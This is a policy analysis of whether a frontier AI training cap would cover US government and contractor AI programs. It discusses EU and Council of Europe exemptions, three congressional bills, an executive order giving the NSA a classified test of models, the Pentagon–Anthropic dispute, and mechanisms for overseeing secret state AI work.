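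A training cap that also covered government contracts would probably keep the American state tier close to the public one for some time, because the government would have to assemble its own team and data center. A cap that exempted contractors might delay the state by only the few months needed to sign agreements, clear staff and move the work to secure buildings. At the pace of 2026, a six-month delay would leave the state's time horizon at about a third of what it would otherwise have been, and after that the gap between the tiers would start to grow.

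## Laws and oversight records on state programs

A few words in a statute would determine whether a training cap exempted government contractors. Most laws and bills on advanced AI regulate companies. Some explicitly exclude military and intelligence work, and others do not mention it.

### Defense and national security in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act does apply to other uses of the same system, for example if a defense ministry lent its model to the police for ordinary investigations.

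EU lawmakers had little choice but to exempt national security from the AI Act, because the union's founding treaty leaves it to the member countries. The Act's extra duties for the strongest general-purpose models wouldn't cover a secret state model anyway, because they apply to providers that put models on the European market, and an agency would keep such a model for itself.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to protect human rights and democracy when they or companies use AI, but it doesn't limit how capable AI may be. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence." Governments also don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security, as long as that work respects international law and democratic institutions. Intelligence agencies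 can therefore avoid the convention's new duties, though existing human rights law still applies to them.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, but those laws could not fill any gap in oversight of the NSA, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies without Congress's permission.

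As introduced in July, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition excluded "lawful federal activity", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so damage from a lawful American cyberattack would not count, however large. The exclusion doesn't by itself exempt an agency that builds a model. Trahan's November revision added a category of risk from recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

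Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Even if the act covered government agencies, it would have little effect on a secret model, because an agency would never release it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to a training cap. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, could make companies limit how much they put into development or how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Frontier time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period at METR's doubling time.

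*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties for "frontier labs" but does not mention models that agencies build for themselves. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss military or intelligence models under any of the three bills.

A training cap that didn't mention federal agencies would probably be read as exempting them. In a 2019 patent case, *Return Mail v. Postal Service*, the Supreme Court repeated its long-standing presumption that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. If a law defined a developer as a person who trains a frontier model, it might not cover the NSA, but it would cover a company that trained one for the NSA. The cap could therefore still slow state programs considerably by restricting their contractors, unless officials persuaded Congress to exempt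 those companies.

### Amodei's proposals for companies and for the state

Amodei's November framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's (2026) June plan also put its testing duties on "frontier AI developers". A draft bill that the company circulated in October was weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

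In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also proposed limits on the state. He wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying commercial data on Americans for mass analysis. He suggested that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons used abroad. These rules would restrict what a government does with AI but not how capable its AI may be. He called for democracies to produce enough "classified AI compute" together, so he evidently expected state programs to grow.

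His proposal most relevant to a hidden gap is that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. A commercial ceiling would make this right hard to honor. If prosecutors used a model above the ceiling, the court would have to give the defense the same model or make the prosecutors use a capped one. If the government's model was classified, defendants also couldn't check that their own was as capable.

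### A draft treaty that would bind governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed direct limits on states in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Member countries would also register their AI chips and let other members verify how the chips are used. Monitoring would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

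The duties fall on countries, so a military laboratory would have to obey the same training limit as a company. If every country complied, the state tier could exceed the public tier only through existing secret models and asset gain. Compliance would be hard to verify because governments would have to let rivals monitor computers in some of their most secret buildings, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse. The institute acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

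### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and American officials have used it to evaluate companies' AI rather than to limit their own. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models".

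The order also created a voluntary procedure for developers, who can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which officials help choose. The order disclaims any mandatory license for developing or releasing AI. The agencies completed the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know the threshold or the terms companies accepted.

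In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer can decline the program but "can't decline the label", and cannot see or contest the test behind it. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access, but Trump refused to sign it. At METR's doubling time, frontier time horizons grow by about 21 percent in 30 days and 77 percent in 90. Early access could put the government ahead of the trusted partners by roughly these amounts. Its lead over the public could be longer, because general release may come weeks after the partners get the model.

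Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on national security AI. It instructs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Together, the two documents gave agencies a way to examine new models early and an instruction to use them widely. The memorandum also bans "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of Americans, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). But that wording mainly covers surveillance that other rules already prohibit.

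### Transparency and the case for a secret test

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected to giving so much power to an intelligence agency. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) noted that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's auditor. Journalists, academics and smaller companies would have no way to tell whether officials applied the threshold consistently. She contrasted this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and courts can review the records.

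Hickok also argued that nobody could get the test or its results through freedom of information requests. The order doesn't change the law on such requests, but that law already exempts properly classified material. Congress could still hold hearings or ask GAO to investigate, though the order doesn't give Congress regular information.

Under President Biden, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had set up a more open arrangement. It called for the Commerce Department to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, while other agencies did classified tests in their own specialties. CAISI inherited the Commerce Department's role. Hickok wrote that, days after the June order, news emerged that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

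The government has good security reasons to keep the test itself secret. As Hickok acknowledged, publishing it could show attackers which methods officials can detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. These arguments are much weaker for withholding general figures, such as how many models officials have tested, how many crossed the threshold and how many companies refused access.

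The Congressional Research Service warned that the secret system could attract attackers because federal networks would hold sensitive details about several companies' models in one place. It also warned that voluntary reviews could leave gaps if major developers declined to participate.

Intelligence officials later gained a larger role in overseeing companies. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By December, the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies that want to use the companies' models, so he has a reason to judge a model partly by its value to those agencies.

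### Models that companies use only internally

The executive order's 30-day window opens only when a developer plans to give a model to outsiders. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this a loophole. The institute, founded by former Trump officials, estimates that companies' unreleased models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. A company that never released a model, such as Safe Superintelligence, could avoid the process entirely. The June suspension had a similar gap, because its controls covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A successor to Mythos reportedly finished training later that month under no controls.

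The institute proposed three remedies. Officials could interpret the voluntary framework to include internal models, or the president could require companies to submit a model as soon as it matched or beat their previous best. Under the third, companies would report their internal models' test scores and computing power, perhaps every month.

Either of the first two remedies could turn a review into privileged access. If the NSA could use each new model almost as soon as company staff could, agencies would lag developers by much less. Under a release cap, this would be the growth model's case of full state access. With monthly reports, officials would learn what the models could do without getting access to them.

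A coalition of advocacy groups wanted independent auditors to evaluate AI models. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), the groups asked the Senate to require transparent evaluations before companies deploy models, "both internally and externally". They complained that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into unreleased models. Public results would help citizens estimate how capable a company's models were, but would not show what an agency had added to them with secret data.

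### The biodefense projects disclosed in 2001

On September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret American biodefense projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to produce a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine, because Russian scientists had reported making such a strain.

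The projects were meant to improve defenses, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". Government lawyers disagreed about whether a bomb built only for tests broke that rule. An AI agency could face a similar dispute if it trained a model to attack power grids so that it could study how to protect them.

Officials in each agency knew about their own project, but former members of the Clinton administration told the newspaper that coordination was so poor that even the White House had not known the full extent of the work. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members exchange to build trust. Reporters, rather than the government's overseers, publicly connected the three projects.

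The disclosure changed little about the research. The CIA had already ended its bomb project, and the Pentagon said it still planned to make the anthrax strain after a legal review. Weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and Congress greatly increased spending on biodefense. The departments that ran such work later reviewed its compliance with the treaty mostly by themselves.

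### What Senator Warner could tell the public about Mythos

Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is one of eight congressional leaders who can receive the most restricted briefings. Even so, when he said in June 2026 that Mythos had broken into classified systems, an unnamed official disputed his account, saying that authorized testers had used it on internal networks.

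The two versions describe very different abilities, because a model that breaks in from outside has to get past defenses, while authorized testers may start inside them. Warner couldn't show the classified test results to an independent expert, and the official had a reason to make the government's networks seem safer than they were. Warner had better access to secrets than almost anyone else in Congress, but the public still got only an alarming claim and an anonymous denial.

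The NSA could have cleared up much of the confusion with a short unclassified statement on whether the testers started with access to the networks and how much they helped the model. The statement need not have named any system or flaw.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier might try to limit a state program through its terms of sale. In February 2026, Anthropic told the Defense Department that it must not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Klare, the designation essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude.

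Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

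The rulings concern whether officials may punish a supplier for seeking restrictions, not whether they may ignore restrictions in a contract they have signed. A supplier's best protection is the ability to change or shut down its model, which lets it enforce its terms without going to court. The appeals court's reasoning weakens that protection because the court let the government treat a similar kind of control as a reason to avoid a supplier.

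If an agency ran the model on its own classified computers, the supplier might never learn that the agency had broken the terms. If the supplier did find out and sued, its lawsuit might still fail because of secrecy. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrets prevent judges from deciding a contract claim, generally neither side can win relief.

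Agencies can also resist suppliers' terms by ending contracts with uncooperative companies, a power the June memorandum gives them. A training cap that exempted government work would leave companies with even less power to negotiate. Anthropic could refuse a Pentagon contract in 2026 and still build its next model for other customers, but under such a cap, a developer that refused would lose its only legal way to build one.

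### Ways to check a secret AI program

Outside experts with security clearances could test a state model directly, as the MEDEA scientists examined spy-satellite data. But the agency under review could choose sympathetic experts, restrict what they saw or revoke their clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left clearance decisions largely to the executive branch. An established group can also lose its funding. JASON, whose academic scientists have advised the government on secret technology since 1960, nearly closed in 2019 after the Pentagon ended its contract, but the Energy Department's nuclear security agency took over as its sponsor. Congress could protect AI reviewers better by giving them fixed terms and their own budget.

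Inspectors general already have staff inside the agencies, with clearances and the power to demand documents. In 2004, the CIA's inspector general reported that interrogators had waterboarded prisoners more often and in a different way than Justice Department lawyers had approved. The public could not read most of the findings until 2009. But inspectors are vulnerable to the executive branch they investigate. The defense secretary can block an audit that involves sensitive intelligence or military plans, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's.

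Regular reports to Congress, with public summaries, would let outsiders follow a program over time. Each summary could give the number of secret frontier models, a broad range for their time horizons and a count of serious failures. Agencies would object that even a broad range helps rivals estimate what the agencies can do. Boak used the same argument when he refused to say whether the NSA could break DES. Reporting the range a few months late would reduce that risk.

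A more basic problem is that the agency would write the summary itself. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden already knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but Senate rules prevented him from revealing it. The public found out three months later from Snowden's leak. An inspector general or cleared outsider would therefore need to check each summary against the classified report and say publicly whether it was accurate.

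A cap that applied to contractors would limit state programs more than any report could, because companies have most of the researchers and chips. Its effect would depend on the definition of a contractor. Private organizations run the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories for the Energy Department, so the definition could determine whether the cap covered those laboratories. Regulators would also need permission to read secret contracts.

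Opponents could argue that such a ceiling would slow American state programs while China's continued in secret. This objection is serious because Americans could not check how fast the Chinese programs were moving. Congress could allow exceptions for emergencies and require officials to publish the conditions, as officials did for the 2014 pause on virus research. But a broad exception would recreate the exemption that the law was meant to prevent.

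### Constitutional limits on classifying AI research

A government that wanted to hide the AI frontier might also try to make outside research secret. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify areas of mathematics important to AI, as an earlier government had done with nuclear physics. This is only his account of a private meeting. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, instead proposed moving the leading AI work into a secure project run with the government.

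Ordinary classification rules do not apply to independent scientists. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. The order also bars them from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. To restrict a university team that discovered a training method with its own money, the government would need another legal power, such as a patent secrecy order if the team applied for a patent. A general ban on sharing AI discoveries would need a "born secret" law like the Atomic Energy Act.

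The First Amendment's protection of free speech would be an obstacle to such a law. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden required to censor speech in advance. A trial judge may still block publication of technical information about a weapon, as one did in 1979 with an order against *The Progressive* that no higher court confirmed.

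In the 1990s, the cryptographer Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption software. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was protected speech and that the export license system was an unconstitutional restraint. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. The legal status of a model's parameters is less settled than that of code. Parameters are numbers that no person can read for ideas, so a court might protect a paper about a model more strongly than the model itself.

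The government has much more power over people who agree to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review by giving the government the profits from his book, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Researchers who joined a state program under a training cap would presumably make a similar promise, so the program could lawfully keep much of their new work secret without any new power to classify science.
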